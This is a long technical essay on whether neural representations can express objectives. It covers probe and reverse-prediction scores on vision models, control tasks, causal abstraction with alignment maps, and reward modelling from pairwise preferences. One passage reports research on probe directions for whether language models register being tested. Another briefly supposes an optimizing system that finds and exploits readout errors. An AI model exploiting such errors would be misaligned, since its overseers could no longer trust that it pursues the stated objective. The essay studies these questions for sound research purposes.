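Suppose two quantities each have their own activation, and another 98 activations of equal variance are unrelated to them. A probe recovers both quantities perfectly, but the reverse score is 2/100, or 0.02. The highest possible score depends on the network. With *r* independent quantities, the reverse score cannot exceed the share of total variance in the *r* directions in which the activations vary most (their leading principal components). Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also report the score as a fraction of this limit.

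Spectral concentration considers only those *r* leading directions, and gives each the same weight:

*SC* = (1/*r*) Σᵢ (share of the variance along direction *i* that is linear in *z*), for *i* = 1 to *r*.

It is close to 1 if the quantities account for the main directions in which the activations vary, regardless of how much of the total variance those directions contain.

To measure transfer, the researchers fit a linear readout *r* on pictures in one visual style and apply it to pictures in another. The score is the correlation between *r(h(x))* and *z(x)* in the new style.

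The tests were first tried in a simulation with a known right answer. Pairs of numbers from a square were passed through 256 fixed random waves and then through a small network. In untrained networks, the probe score was close to 1 by a width of about 100, while the reverse score levelled off near 0.2. Networks trained to report the two numbers also had perfect probe scores. At a width of 1,024, their reverse score was 0.9935 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.7841 when it did not. The likely reason is that reading a quantity from a direction with little variance requires large weights, which the penalty discourages. Two networks trained on the same task, with identical probe scores, can therefore differ substantially in how much of their variation the task's quantities explain.

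The other two tests separated the networks less well at this width. Spectral concentration was about 0.71 even without training. A probe fitted on the middle of the square and tested on the edges scored about 0.89 on the untrained network, against 0.996 on the network trained without weight decay.

### Results on vision models

The main experiment used 20,000 cartoon scenes, half in an underwater style and half in a Western style. Each scene contained four people and two animals, and the quantities were their twelve position coordinates. Each table cell gives the result for the trained network, followed by the result for an untrained copy of the same design. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, DeiT from images labelled by category, and CLIP from images with captions. ResNet-50 has an older, convolutional design.

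| Network | Probe *R*² | Reverse *R*² | Fraction of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Transfer correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
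| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.325 / 0.220 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

Training multiplies the reverse score by seven or more in the six transformers, but none of them is close to a linear world model of the positions. In the larger DINOv3 networks, the positions account for a smaller share of the variance, even though probes recover them slightly better. In ResNet-50, by contrast, the untrained copy does better than the trained one on both the probe and transfer. Kutluozen and colleagues leave ResNet-50 out of their counts because the untrained copy's normalisation settings had not been adjusted to the images.

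The probe scores also depend on how the researchers fit the probe. With a fixed penalty on large weights, the untrained base version of DINOv3 scored 0.33 and the trained one 0.88. Choosing the penalty separately for each network raised the untrained score to 0.66 and the trained one to 0.91, which cut the gap by more than half. The untrained activations vary much less, so a probe needs larger weights to use them, and a fixed penalty discourages those weights.

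In an appendix comparison, a linear probe on the raw pixels, shrunk to 32 by 32, recovers the positions with an *R*² of 0.995, better than from any of the networks. The pixels also reach 0.42 of their ceiling in reverse prediction, more than any of the six transformers. Someone who only wants to state an objective about where the dolphin is could therefore use the pixels directly.

A high reverse score therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned anything, which is especially clear on simpler images. On 3D Shapes, a standard set of images of a single coloured object in a plain room, probes did equally well on trained and untrained DINOv3 (0.96), but the reverse score was 0.11 for the trained network and 0.67 for the untrained one. The object's size and the colours account for most of the variation in these images, so a network that barely changes its input gets a high reverse score.

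Which network scores higher also depends on how the quantities are coded. The figures above code cyclic quantities as points on a circle. If each quantity is instead coded as a single number from 0 to 1, the trained network scores higher by 0.075. By Suppes's test, the claim that the untrained network has the higher reverse score is therefore not about the networks alone, unless there is a reason to prefer one coding. Yes-or-no attributes avoid this problem because any two ways of coding them differ only in zero and unit. On photographs of celebrities with 40 such attributes, DINOv3 and CLIP reached 0.28 to 0.36 of the ceiling, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 without training.

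### Which tests matter for stating an objective

An activation's variance does not affect which objectives are expressible. Suppose one activation equals the quantity and has a variance of 1, while a second is unrelated to it and has a variance of 99. The reverse score is 0.01. Multiplying the first activation by 100 raises the reverse score to 0.99, but the same objectives are expressible, because dividing the first activation's weight by 100 recovers every linear readout of the old activations.

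Reverse prediction may even penalize a representation that is meant to serve many objectives. If a network gives each of 100 unrelated quantities its own direction with equal variance, the reverse score for any one of them is 0.01, yet linear readouts can express every weighted sum of all 100. Kutluozen and colleagues similarly say that there is good reason for a general-purpose network to represent more than any one set of quantities, and that we should probably not expect linear world models.

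Variance could still matter for new outcomes. If a quantity changes an activation by only 0.01 for each standard deviation, the readout needs a weight of 100. An unfamiliar drawing style that shifts the activation by 0.05 would then throw the score off by five standard deviations. A system searching for the best-scoring outcome might find and exploit such errors, as with the one harmful plan in 10,000. This worry is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. In the simulation, the untrained network had a reverse score of only about 0.2 and still did fairly well at the edges of the square. Among the six transformers, the large DINOv3 has the lowest reverse score and the highest transfer correlation. Six networks and one change of style are too few to be conclusive, but these results are a reason to test the readout directly on new outcomes instead of inferring its reliability from the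 reverse score.

The correlation of 0.46 ignores errors in the zero and unit of the scores. When those errors are included, the DINOv3 readout's *R*² in the new style was −58.8, far worse than always guessing the average. Rescaling the readout's output using half of the pictures in the new style brought *R*² to 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other. An objective with a fixed threshold, such as "keep the child at least two metres from the water", would fail badly in the new style even though the probe had looked excellent in the old one.

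Some quantities carry over to new values much better than others. In an earlier set of cartoon faces, a readout for face size, fitted on part of the range and tested outside it, had an *R*² of 0.96 on DINOv3 and 0.20 on an untrained network. For skin hue, both networks scored below zero. When a picture contained two faces, the probe had to recover which face had which feature, and *R*² stayed below about 0.45 for every quantity. Many objectives depend on matching features to individuals, because it matters who was hurt and who was helped. A representation can contain all the features while making it hard to tell whose they are.

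The variance tests are also linear, so a low score rules out only linear faithfulness. A network might arrange a quantity's values along a curve, preserving their order and even their distances along it, and still score low.

### When a linear probe fails

Lee and colleagues list networks that do contain such curves, with days of the week on a circle and numbers on a spiral. These examples refute the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that all features are directions. The weak version, which holds that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can reply that any counterexample was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose that anyone who claims a linear representation should specify the model, the place in the network, the feature, the set of inputs and the tolerated error. This is close to the condition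 for faithfulness, with linear functions as the readout class.

A probe may also fail because the researcher picked the wrong quantity. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move were right 99 per cent of the time. The activations contained the information needed to work out a stone's colour, but doing so means combining whose stone it is with whose turn it is, so a linear readout has the same difficulty as with comfort in the heated house.

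An attention probe, which learns how to combine activations from many positions in the text, can recover information that a linear probe misses. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes probes that predict the final answer of DeepSeek-R1, an open language model, from its activations while it is still reasoning. A linear probe was right 32 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for an attention probe. The attention probe did no better than chance when trained on random labels, so it was not simply memorising.

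This last check matters because a sufficiently powerful probe can learn the task by itself. Some researchers still favour the most powerful probe available, arguing that a weak one underestimates how much information is present. Others prefer the simplest probe, so that they can attribute its success to the representation. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the field still disagrees. For objectives, I think stating the readout class mostly resolves the disagreement.

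A linear probe is the right test of whether linear readouts can express an objective, but testing whether the information is present at all requires the strongest probe available.

### Checking what the probe learned by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn without help from the representation. Their probes labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on, using activations from ELMo, a language network. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

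| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate, but the second could have got nearly all of its accuracy by memorising. The control also helped to distinguish trained from untrained networks. A linear probe was almost as accurate on an untrained network (96.3 per cent) as on ELMo's second layer (96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on the trained layer. The probe on the trained layer therefore probably relied less on recognising individual words.

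*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. A good control has to match the shortcut available in each case. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, tests probes that predict which states from a model's reasoning lead to success when researchers insert them elsewhere. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, so that control probes can use position too, and the real probes still did clearly better.

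Comparison with untrained networks is also a useful check for language models, including for properties close to people's values, such as sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) fitted linear probes to BERT, an older language model, and to 100 copies with random weights, to predict whether film reviews were favourable. At every layer, the probe on the trained model easily beat guessing, but its performance was not statistically distinguishable from that of the probes on the random copies. Averaging even random activations over a review probably preserves enough about its words to tell praise from complaint. Beating chance is therefore not enough to show that a probe has found something the model learned in training. The result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because the trained model's advantage grew in later layers and the probes used only 1,000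 sentences.

### Directions that depend on the prompt

Researchers build many recent probes without fitting them to labelled outcomes. They write two sets of prompts that differ in the concept of interest, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction. They then score new inputs by how far their activations lie along that direction. Researchers have built directions this way for truthfulness, refusal, and whether a language model registers that it is being tested.

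Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined the last of these. Two published studies had disagreed about whether the signal grows or shrinks as models get larger. Noël wrote six introductions that presented a task as a test and six that presented it as ordinary use, then paired each test introduction with each ordinary one, keeping the task text identical. Each of the 36 pairs gave one direction per model, and Noël scored each direction by how well it separated 400 other prompts into tests and ordinary requests.

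Across four sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on which two introductions were contrasted. Both published results lie within this range. The correlation was positive for 21 pairs of introductions and negative for 15. For example, an introduction telling the model that supervisors were monitoring a trial gave +0.94 when contrasted with one about an agent midway through a job, and −0.82 when contrasted with one about a private everyday chat.

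A correlation over four models could easily be noise, so Noël repeated the calculation on separate halves of the 400 prompts. The trends for the 36 pairs largely reproduced, with a correlation of 0.87 between the halves after correcting for the smaller samples. Directions from the same pair of introductions but different tasks were also almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular), compared with an average of 0.37 across different pairs.

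Differences between models accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the variance in the scores. Most of the difficulty in comparing models came from their ranking changing with the introduction, which more test items cannot fix. Noël estimates that a sound comparison needs about nine introductions, if the models differ as much as the published figures imply. The models' share of the variance was larger in two other families, at 3.2 and 13.1 per cent, but still small.

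Another weakness of the 400 prompts was that a classifier could separate the tests from the ordinary requests almost perfectly just by counting words. Noël also built directions from scrambled labels, which contained no information about testing, and these directions still reached 70 to 116 per cent of the published scores.

The models may still represent being tested. But a direction for "good outcome" built from one pair of prompts is open to the same doubt, because other wordings of "good" might rank the same outcomes differently. The choice of scoring labels also matters. In *Exposure is not manifestation*, Shin (2026) tested one readout on 720 chatbot replies against two sets of labels. The readout scored 0.80 (chance is 0.5) at detecting whether a prompt had encouraged bad behaviour such as flattery, but only 0.69 on the same replies at detecting whether the behaviour appeared in the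 reply.

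## Matching a network to an algorithm by intervening on it

A probe can recover a quantity that the network never uses. Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. One activation equals *a*, another equals *b* + *c*, and the output is *a* + (*b* + *c*). A third activation equals *a* + *b* but has no connection to the output. A probe can recover *a* + *b* perfectly from the third activation, but deleting that activation would not change the output. Value-relevant quantities can also go unused. For example, a network that scores treatment plans might represent whether the patient consented but give the same score either way.

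Causal abstraction is a theory of what interventions on a network must show to establish that the network carries out a particular algorithm.

### Swapping an intermediate sum

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat the network and the algorithm as two causal models. Each is a set of variables with rules for computing them from one another. The network's variables are its activations, and the algorithm's are quantities that people understand. An intervention fixes some variables and lets the rules compute the rest. Let *τ* translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let *ω* translate interventions in the same direction. The algorithm is an exact description of the network if, for every intervention *I* that *ω* covers,

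*τ*(state of the network after *I*) = state of the algorithm after *ω(I)*.

Intervening on the network and then translating the resulting state must give the same result as translating the intervention and then performing it on the algorithm. This resembles the condition for a structure-preserving map, where the relation to preserve is "this intervention leads to that state". A constructive abstraction also requires each variable of the algorithm to have its own group of activations, with no overlap between groups. *τ* may ignore some activations.

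The algorithm first computes *S* = *a* + *b* and then outputs *S* + *c*. An interchange intervention runs a model on one input but replaces a variable with the value it has for another input. If the main input is 1, 2, 3 and the other is 4, 5, 8, then *S* changes from 3 to 9, and the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12. The table compares the algorithm with the network above and with a plain network whose two activations are *a* + *b* and *c*.

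| Network | Activation replaced | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | *a* + *b* | 12 |
| With idle activation | *a* + *b* | 6 |
| With idle activation | *a* | 9 |
| With idle activation | *b* + *c* | 14 |

Both networks add correctly without intervention, but only the plain network matches the algorithm. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of interventions after which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats 100 per cent as an exact match and anything lower as an approximate one. If all the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9, the plain network scores 100 per cent. The other network scores 6.7 per cent when the idle activation is replaced, and no choice of activations raises its score above 10 per cent.

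A network may also spread a quantity over several activations. Geiger and colleagues describe one that computes "both inputs are 1" from two activations, which hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Neither activation equals either input, but undoing the rotation gives an exact match. Researchers therefore often use an invertible function, called an alignment map, to convert the activations into new coordinates. They replace some of these coordinates, then convert them all back into activations. They usually train the map until the network's outputs after these replacements agree with the algorithm's.

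### An alignment map can create the match

This training can succeed for the wrong reason. In the network with the idle activation, change the coordinates to

*u* = *a* + *b*, *v* = *a* − (*a* + *b*), *w* = *b* + *c*.

If we now replace *u* = 3 with 9, keep *v* = −2 and *w* = 5, and convert back, the activation for *a* becomes 9 − 2 = 7. The output is then 7 + 5 = 12, which matches the algorithm's output. The outputs match for all inputs, so the accuracy rises to 100 per cent. The map reads the sum from the idle activation and writes it into one that affects the output, although the network itself has no such connection.

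Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that an unrestricted alignment map can do this almost anywhere. Any algorithm for a task matches any network under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs have the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations makes each possible output the clear winner.
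- The network has enough activations, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own and leave at least one spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof uses the alignment map as a lookup table. Since different inputs have different activations, the map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variable for it, and put the result in one coordinate. The remaining coordinates record which input it was. Replacing the variable then usually produces a combination of coordinates that no input gives. The map can convert this combination into any activations, including ones that produce the algorithm's answer. There are countably many such combinations and uncountably many suitable activations, so each combination can have its own activations.

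The theorem does not cover untrained networks, which fail the last condition, but Sutter and colleagues tested them too. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each model read that two people found something and that one of them gave it to someone, and then had to name the recipient. The algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first. With an invertible neural network as the alignment map, the accuracy was 100 per cent for untrained models of every size. Untrained models cannot do the task, so the map must have supplied the ability to do it.

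In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained two networks to compute the same function with different algorithms, so they knew which algorithm each network used. The function was "*P* and *Q*, or *Q* and *R*", where *P*, *Q* and *R* are yes-or-no facts. One network found the two conjunctions first, and the other found *Q* and "*P* or *R*" first. In the second layer, linear alignment maps matched each network perfectly to its own algorithm. They matched the first network to the other algorithm with only about 75 per cent accuracy, and the second with about 65 per cent. Non-linear maps matched both networks almost perfectly to both algorithms, so the matches no longer showed which algorithm a network used.

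The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it. One algorithm for comparing pairs of vectors copies the first vector into its intermediate variable, and accuracy for this algorithm stayed around 50 per cent even with non-linear maps. A map could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99 per cent accuracy, but accuracy was at most 55 per cent with 1.28 million examples. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small for the complicated function that the proof describes.

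### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman made a similar objection to Bertrand Russell's view that people can know only the structure of the physical world. Newman argued, and Russell conceded, that if we claim only that some relation gives a set of things a certain structure, we claim little more than how many things there are. Suppose someone claims that four objects have the structure of a parent with three children. We can pick any one of the objects and pair it with each of the other three. Those pairs are a relation with the required structure, so the claim is true of any four objects.

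The same trick would make weighing trivial. If we give each stone a different number at random, we can still define a relation among the numbers that mirrors "heavier than" by listing every pair in which the first number's stone is heavier than the second's. A claim to have measured weight is informative because the relation among the numbers is "greater than", which nobody chose to fit the stones.

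An unrestricted alignment map has the same freedom as Newman's list of pairs. Two of the theorem's conditions, that different inputs produce different activations and that there are enough activations for the variables, require little more than enough states. The result is slightly less empty than Newman's because the network's inputs and outputs are fixed in advance. A perfect match therefore still implies that the network gets the right answers, but it is almost no evidence of how the network computes them.

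### Restricting the map, or testing it on new inputs

One reply is to specify the allowed maps before the test, as we specify "greater than" before weighing. The method Sutter and colleagues examined used only rotations and reflections originally. These rule out the false match in the adding network, because replacing a rotated coordinate writes to the same direction it reads from, and the idle direction does not affect the output. Linear maps also distinguished the two algorithms for *P*, *Q* and *R*.

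But a linear restriction needs a justification, because some networks represent quantities non-linearly and a linear test could miss a computation that takes place. Lee and colleagues cite work on two language models that found linear representations of relations between things often mentioned together in text, such as a country and its capital, but not between things mentioned together less often, such as a company and its chief executive. If values follow the same pattern, a linear test will work best for distinctions that people write about often. Sutter and colleagues found that the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. This inclined them to trust linear maps here, though they admit that they have no formal argument for doing so.

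The other reply is to require the map to work on inputs unlike those used to fit it. In the main language-model experiment, the new test sentences reused names from the sentences used to fit the map. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for fitting and testing, they could no longer find a match for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still matched perfectly and the linear map did fairly well. This is the best evidence that the objection can be met in practice, though it comes from one model and one task.

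The choice of new inputs matters, since new sentences alone did not expose the false match. A flexible map might also pass a harder test by learning the algorithm itself, especially if the algorithm is simple. Running the same test on an untrained network helps guard against this, as it does for linear probes.

### Whether operations carry over to the features

An interchange intervention usually tests one change at a time, but plans combine many changes. Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, asks whether operations compose in a network's features as they do in the world. If *T* is a change to an input *x*, such as rotating its hue around the colour wheel, the features need an operator *O* with

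*O(h(x))* = *h(T(x))* for every input *x*.

Such an operator exists exactly when any two inputs with the same activations still have the same activations after the change. Similarly, when an agent merges states, each action must take those states to the same groups.

A probe can read a quantity perfectly from a representation that lacks the information needed to predict how that quantity would change. Suppose a representation contains one person's wealth but not another's. If the two people exchanged fortunes, the first person's new wealth could not be determined from the representation, because it would equal the second person's old wealth. The activations are enough to express an objective that concerns only the first person, but not to work out how the exchange would affect it.

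If exact operators exist for all the changes, they automatically compose correctly. In practice, researchers fit approximate operators, and Sun grades them with four measures.

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Feature-target error | The operator's result with the activations for the input after the real change |
| Chain-target error | The result of several operators in a row with the activations after all the real changes |
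| Composition defect | Two operators in a row with the single operator for the combined change |
| Consumer error | The outputs that later parts of the system compute from the operator's result and from the real activations |

No measure is enough by itself. Operators that leave the activations unchanged have a composition defect of zero, because doing nothing twice is the same as doing nothing once, but they do not track any real change. Sun therefore compares every operator with doing nothing. The consumer error matters because a random rotation could score better than a correctly fitted operator on a geometric measure while destroying the behaviour that depended on the features.

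For hue, operators built from the measured structure predicted the features of recoloured images with a relative error of 0.17 to 0.40 per cent, more than ten times better than applying no operator. Predictions stayed accurate over chains of hue changes but got steadily worse over chains of heat diffusion, which blurs an image, with scores falling from 0.760 to 0.481. The orderly structure of hue was slightly purer in an untrained network than in a trained one, so Sun attributes much of it to the images and the network's design. Colour is also much simpler than consent or harm, for which there are no agreed rules about how changes combine.

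Sun also shows that a representation can identify every hue and still lack a linear operator for rotating the hue. Suppose it contains cos *t*, sin *t* and cos 2*t* for hue *t*. Rotating the hue turns cos 2*t* into a mixture of cos 2*t* and sin 2*t*. But sin 2*t* equals 2 sin *t* cos *t*, a product that no linear operator can compute from those three numbers. Adding sin 2*t* as a fourth number solves the problem, as adding *recovered* × *told* did for the patient.

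### When the pattern differs from the computation

Even a well-designed intervention tests only the quantities that researchers think of testing, and they often choose these by looking for strong patterns in the activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can mislead. They describe a small network trained to report two yes-or-no features of its input, an easy one that is linear in the input and a hard one that is highly non-linear. The network reported both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 per cent.

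Part of the reason is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Non-linear features can also take several forms that no linear map converts into one another, which spreads their variance over more directions. The bias also affects comparisons between networks. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. If consent is a hard feature and politeness an easy one, two networks could look alike because both represent politeness, even if only one uses consent.

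Lampinen and colleagues take homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it, as the extreme case. Each step produces an encrypted result, which decrypts to the result of the same step in the original computation. The system therefore carries out the algorithm exactly, although its designers chose a format that hides every intermediate quantity. Lampinen and colleagues note that the method is too slow for many practical uses, which may hint at why learned systems tend towards simpler formats.

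Encrypted computation is a problem for both sides of the dispute over alignment maps. A linear map would miss the computation, while an unrestricted map would find it along with many others that do not take place. Unlike a lookup table, a decryption key is short and works on every new message. This suggests that a map's simplicity and its success on new inputs are better reasons to trust it than linearity alone.

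Researchers cannot be sure that interventions have revealed everything a network uses. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a strong intervention on one feature may overwhelm the effects of others, making that feature look like the only cause of the behaviour. An objective that depends on one of the overlooked features would then seem irrelevant to the network's behaviour.

### What to fix before testing a value-relevant relation

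Suppose researchers want to know whether a network that scores treatment plans uses the patient's consent. They first have to write down an algorithm, such as "the expected benefit if the patient consented, and zero otherwise", and the most likely alternative, which might check for a signed form instead of consent. The two algorithms give the same score in most cases, so the researchers need to test cases where the scores differ, such as a patient who signed under pressure or one who agreed aloud but never signed.

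Researchers also have to choose the layer, the number of coordinates to replace and the class of alignment maps before seeing any results. Otherwise they can keep enlarging the map until the accuracy is high. The same map should fail on an untrained network, and it should fail to match the rival algorithm in cases that distinguish the two algorithms.

The inputs for the final test should differ from the training inputs in ways that matter for the objective. Using new names for patients may be enough to expose a lookup table, but testing a claim about consent in general also requires new treatments and new ways of giving or refusing consent. If plans can change consent more than once, the test should include repeated changes, such as a patient agreeing, withdrawing and agreeing again.

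Finally, the researchers must decide what counts as agreement between the outputs. Sutter and colleagues use interchange-intervention accuracy to check only whether the network's top answer is right. This check can support a claim about which plan the network would choose. If the objective will be averaged over uncertain outcomes, the gaps between the network's scores must also be right after each intervention, up to a change of zero and unit that stays the same throughout the test.

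## Human choices between two replies, read from hidden states

Researchers can test a network against a written algorithm for consent, but nobody has written one for what makes a chatbot's reply good, so developers infer the standard from people's choices. They show a person two replies to the same request, record which one the person prefers, and repeat this many thousands of times.

A person could choose between two replies in two ways. They may value each reply separately and pick the one they value more. Or their preference may exist only in the comparison, as in rock-paper-scissors, where whether rock wins depends on the other player's hand. If each reply has its own value, a readout that takes one reply's activations at a time can reproduce people's preferences, but otherwise it has to take both replies together.

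### One score per reply

Developers usually assume that each reply has its own value. They train a reward model, a network that gives each reply a single score, and then use the scores to train the chatbot. Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *d* = *r(A)* − *r(B)* is the difference between the scores of replies *A* and *B*, then

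probability that a person prefers *A* to *B* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ).

Equal scores give each reply a 50 per cent chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent. The gap *d* is the log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two replies' chances of winning.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, states exactly when such scores exist. The log odds must add up to zero around any cycle of compared replies, such as from *A* to *B* to *C* and back to *A*. For example, if they are 1 for *A* over *B* and 1 for *B* over *C*, they must be 2 for *A* over *C*. When this condition holds and comparisons connect all the replies, the scores are unique up to an added constant. We can find them by giving one reply a score of 0 and adding up the log odds along any chain of comparisons from it to another reply. The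 condition guarantees that every chain to the same reply gives the same score.

This is more than an interval scale provides, because the unit is no longer arbitrary. But the unit depends on an assumption about people. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives one version, in which each annotator judges both replies with some personal bias and picks the one that seems better, and the biases follow a logistic distribution. The spread of the biases therefore sets the unit. If annotators' biases varied twice as widely for poems as for recipes, the same difference in quality would produce half the score gap for poems.

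If we trust only the order of the scores, meaning which reply people choose more often, the scores form an ordinal scale and their averages are meaningless.

A small gap may also mean that most people missed an important difference. Suppose one of two replies contains a dangerous error, one annotator in ten notices it, and the rest choose at random. The reply without the error wins 55 per cent of the time, which gives a gap of 0.2. A reply that was only slightly better written could produce the same gap. Xing proves that choices alone cannot distinguish a small difference from a large one that few people notice.

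Uneven attention can reverse the fitted order. In Xing's example, *A* is better than *B*, and *B* is better than *C*. About 60 per cent of people prefer *A* to *B*, 60 per cent prefer *A* to *C*, and 88 per cent prefer *B* to *C*, because the difference between *B* and *C* is the easiest to notice. The majority is right about every pair, so a score that preserves the order exists. But if the three pairs are equally common in the data, the standard method, a Bradley–Terry fit, puts *B* first. This is because the fit has to match the sum of each reply's win rates, which is 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 for *A* and 0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28 for *B*.

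### Rewards that choices cannot tell apart

When an agent acts over many steps, people compare stretches of behaviour, and the reward model has to divide credit among the steps. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions would produce the same choices, so that even unlimited data could not distinguish them.

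Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and we change a reward function by adding 4.5 whenever the agent enters the kitchen and subtracting 5 on the next step. Discounted to the time of entry, the 5 is worth 4.5, so the two changes cancel. If the agent never starts in the kitchen, the total reward for every complete course of behaviour stays the same, so comparing complete courses cannot reveal the change. Comparing shorter stretches can, because some of them end in the kitchen before the 5 is subtracted.

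| People's choices | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| Noisy, between stretches of any length | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy, between complete courses | Changes like the one in the kitchen, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Between lotteries over complete courses | The same, and the unit |
| Error-free, between stretches of any length | Rewards for impossible steps, the unit and, in some worlds, any order-preserving change that keeps zero at zero |

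"Noisy" here means that people choose between totals as the Bradley–Terry model describes. Noisy choices reveal more than error-free ones because people make fewer mistakes when the gap is larger. If people never made mistakes, a slight preference and a strong one would lead to the same choices. Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Real annotators are unlikely to follow that form perfectly.

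Many of these ambiguities do no harm if the agent only has to find the best policy in the same world. Error-free choices are an exception because they show only which option is better, and an agent whose actions have uncertain results also needs to know by how much. Ambiguities can also cause trouble when the world changes. If a door was locked throughout the comparisons and is later unlocked, the data don't constrain the learned reward for walking through it.

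### Why a cycle needs more than one number

In rock-paper-scissors, a single score would have to put rock above scissors, scissors above paper and paper above rock, so rock's score would have to be higher than itself. Two numbers per hand are enough, if we also change the rule for comparing them. Place three arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

- rock at (1, 0)
- scissors at (−0.5, 0.866)
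- paper at (−0.5, −0.866).

The score for a hand at (*x*₁, *y*₁) against one at (*x*₂, *y*₂) is *x*₁*y*₂ − *y*₁*x*₂. For rock against scissors this is 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866. Scissors against paper and paper against rock also give 0.866, and swapping the two hands changes the sign. If we treat the score as log odds, each hand beats the next 70 per cent of the time.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, built a general preference model on this rule. A language model assigns each reply a vector. Applying the rule to successive pairs of coordinates and adding the results gives the log odds that reply A is preferred to reply B. If every vector has the form (*r*, 1), the rule gives *r(A)* − *r(B)*, which is the Bradley–Terry model. With twice as many coordinates as replies, the vectors can reproduce any table of pairwise log odds. A perfect fit with that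 many coordinates is therefore no evidence about the structure of people's preferences, just as a lookup table is no evidence about a representation.

Two coordinates can't represent a fourth reply that beats all three members of a cycle. Under the rule, a vector beats only those that lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, and three vectors that form a cycle never fit inside half a turn. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* and propose a hybrid that adds an ordinary score to the vectors, so that the fourth reply can win with a high score.

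Both teams tested their models on cycles they had constructed. Zhang and colleagues started from replies with separate AI ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and changed which quality decided the preference from pair to pair until the preferences formed a cycle. Their model got 100 per cent of the pairs right, and Bradley–Terry models got between 50 and 63 per cent. A model that gives each reply a single score could not have exceeded 67 per cent, because it must get at least one pair wrong in every cycle of three.

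The gains are smaller and less consistent on ordinary preference data. The table gives average accuracy on two reward-model benchmarks, using the best number of coordinates in each case. Zhang and colleagues ran the first benchmark, and Huang and colleagues ran the second.

| Benchmark and language model | Bradley–Terry | General model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | 74.9% | 82.3% | – |
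| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.6% | 91.9% | – |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
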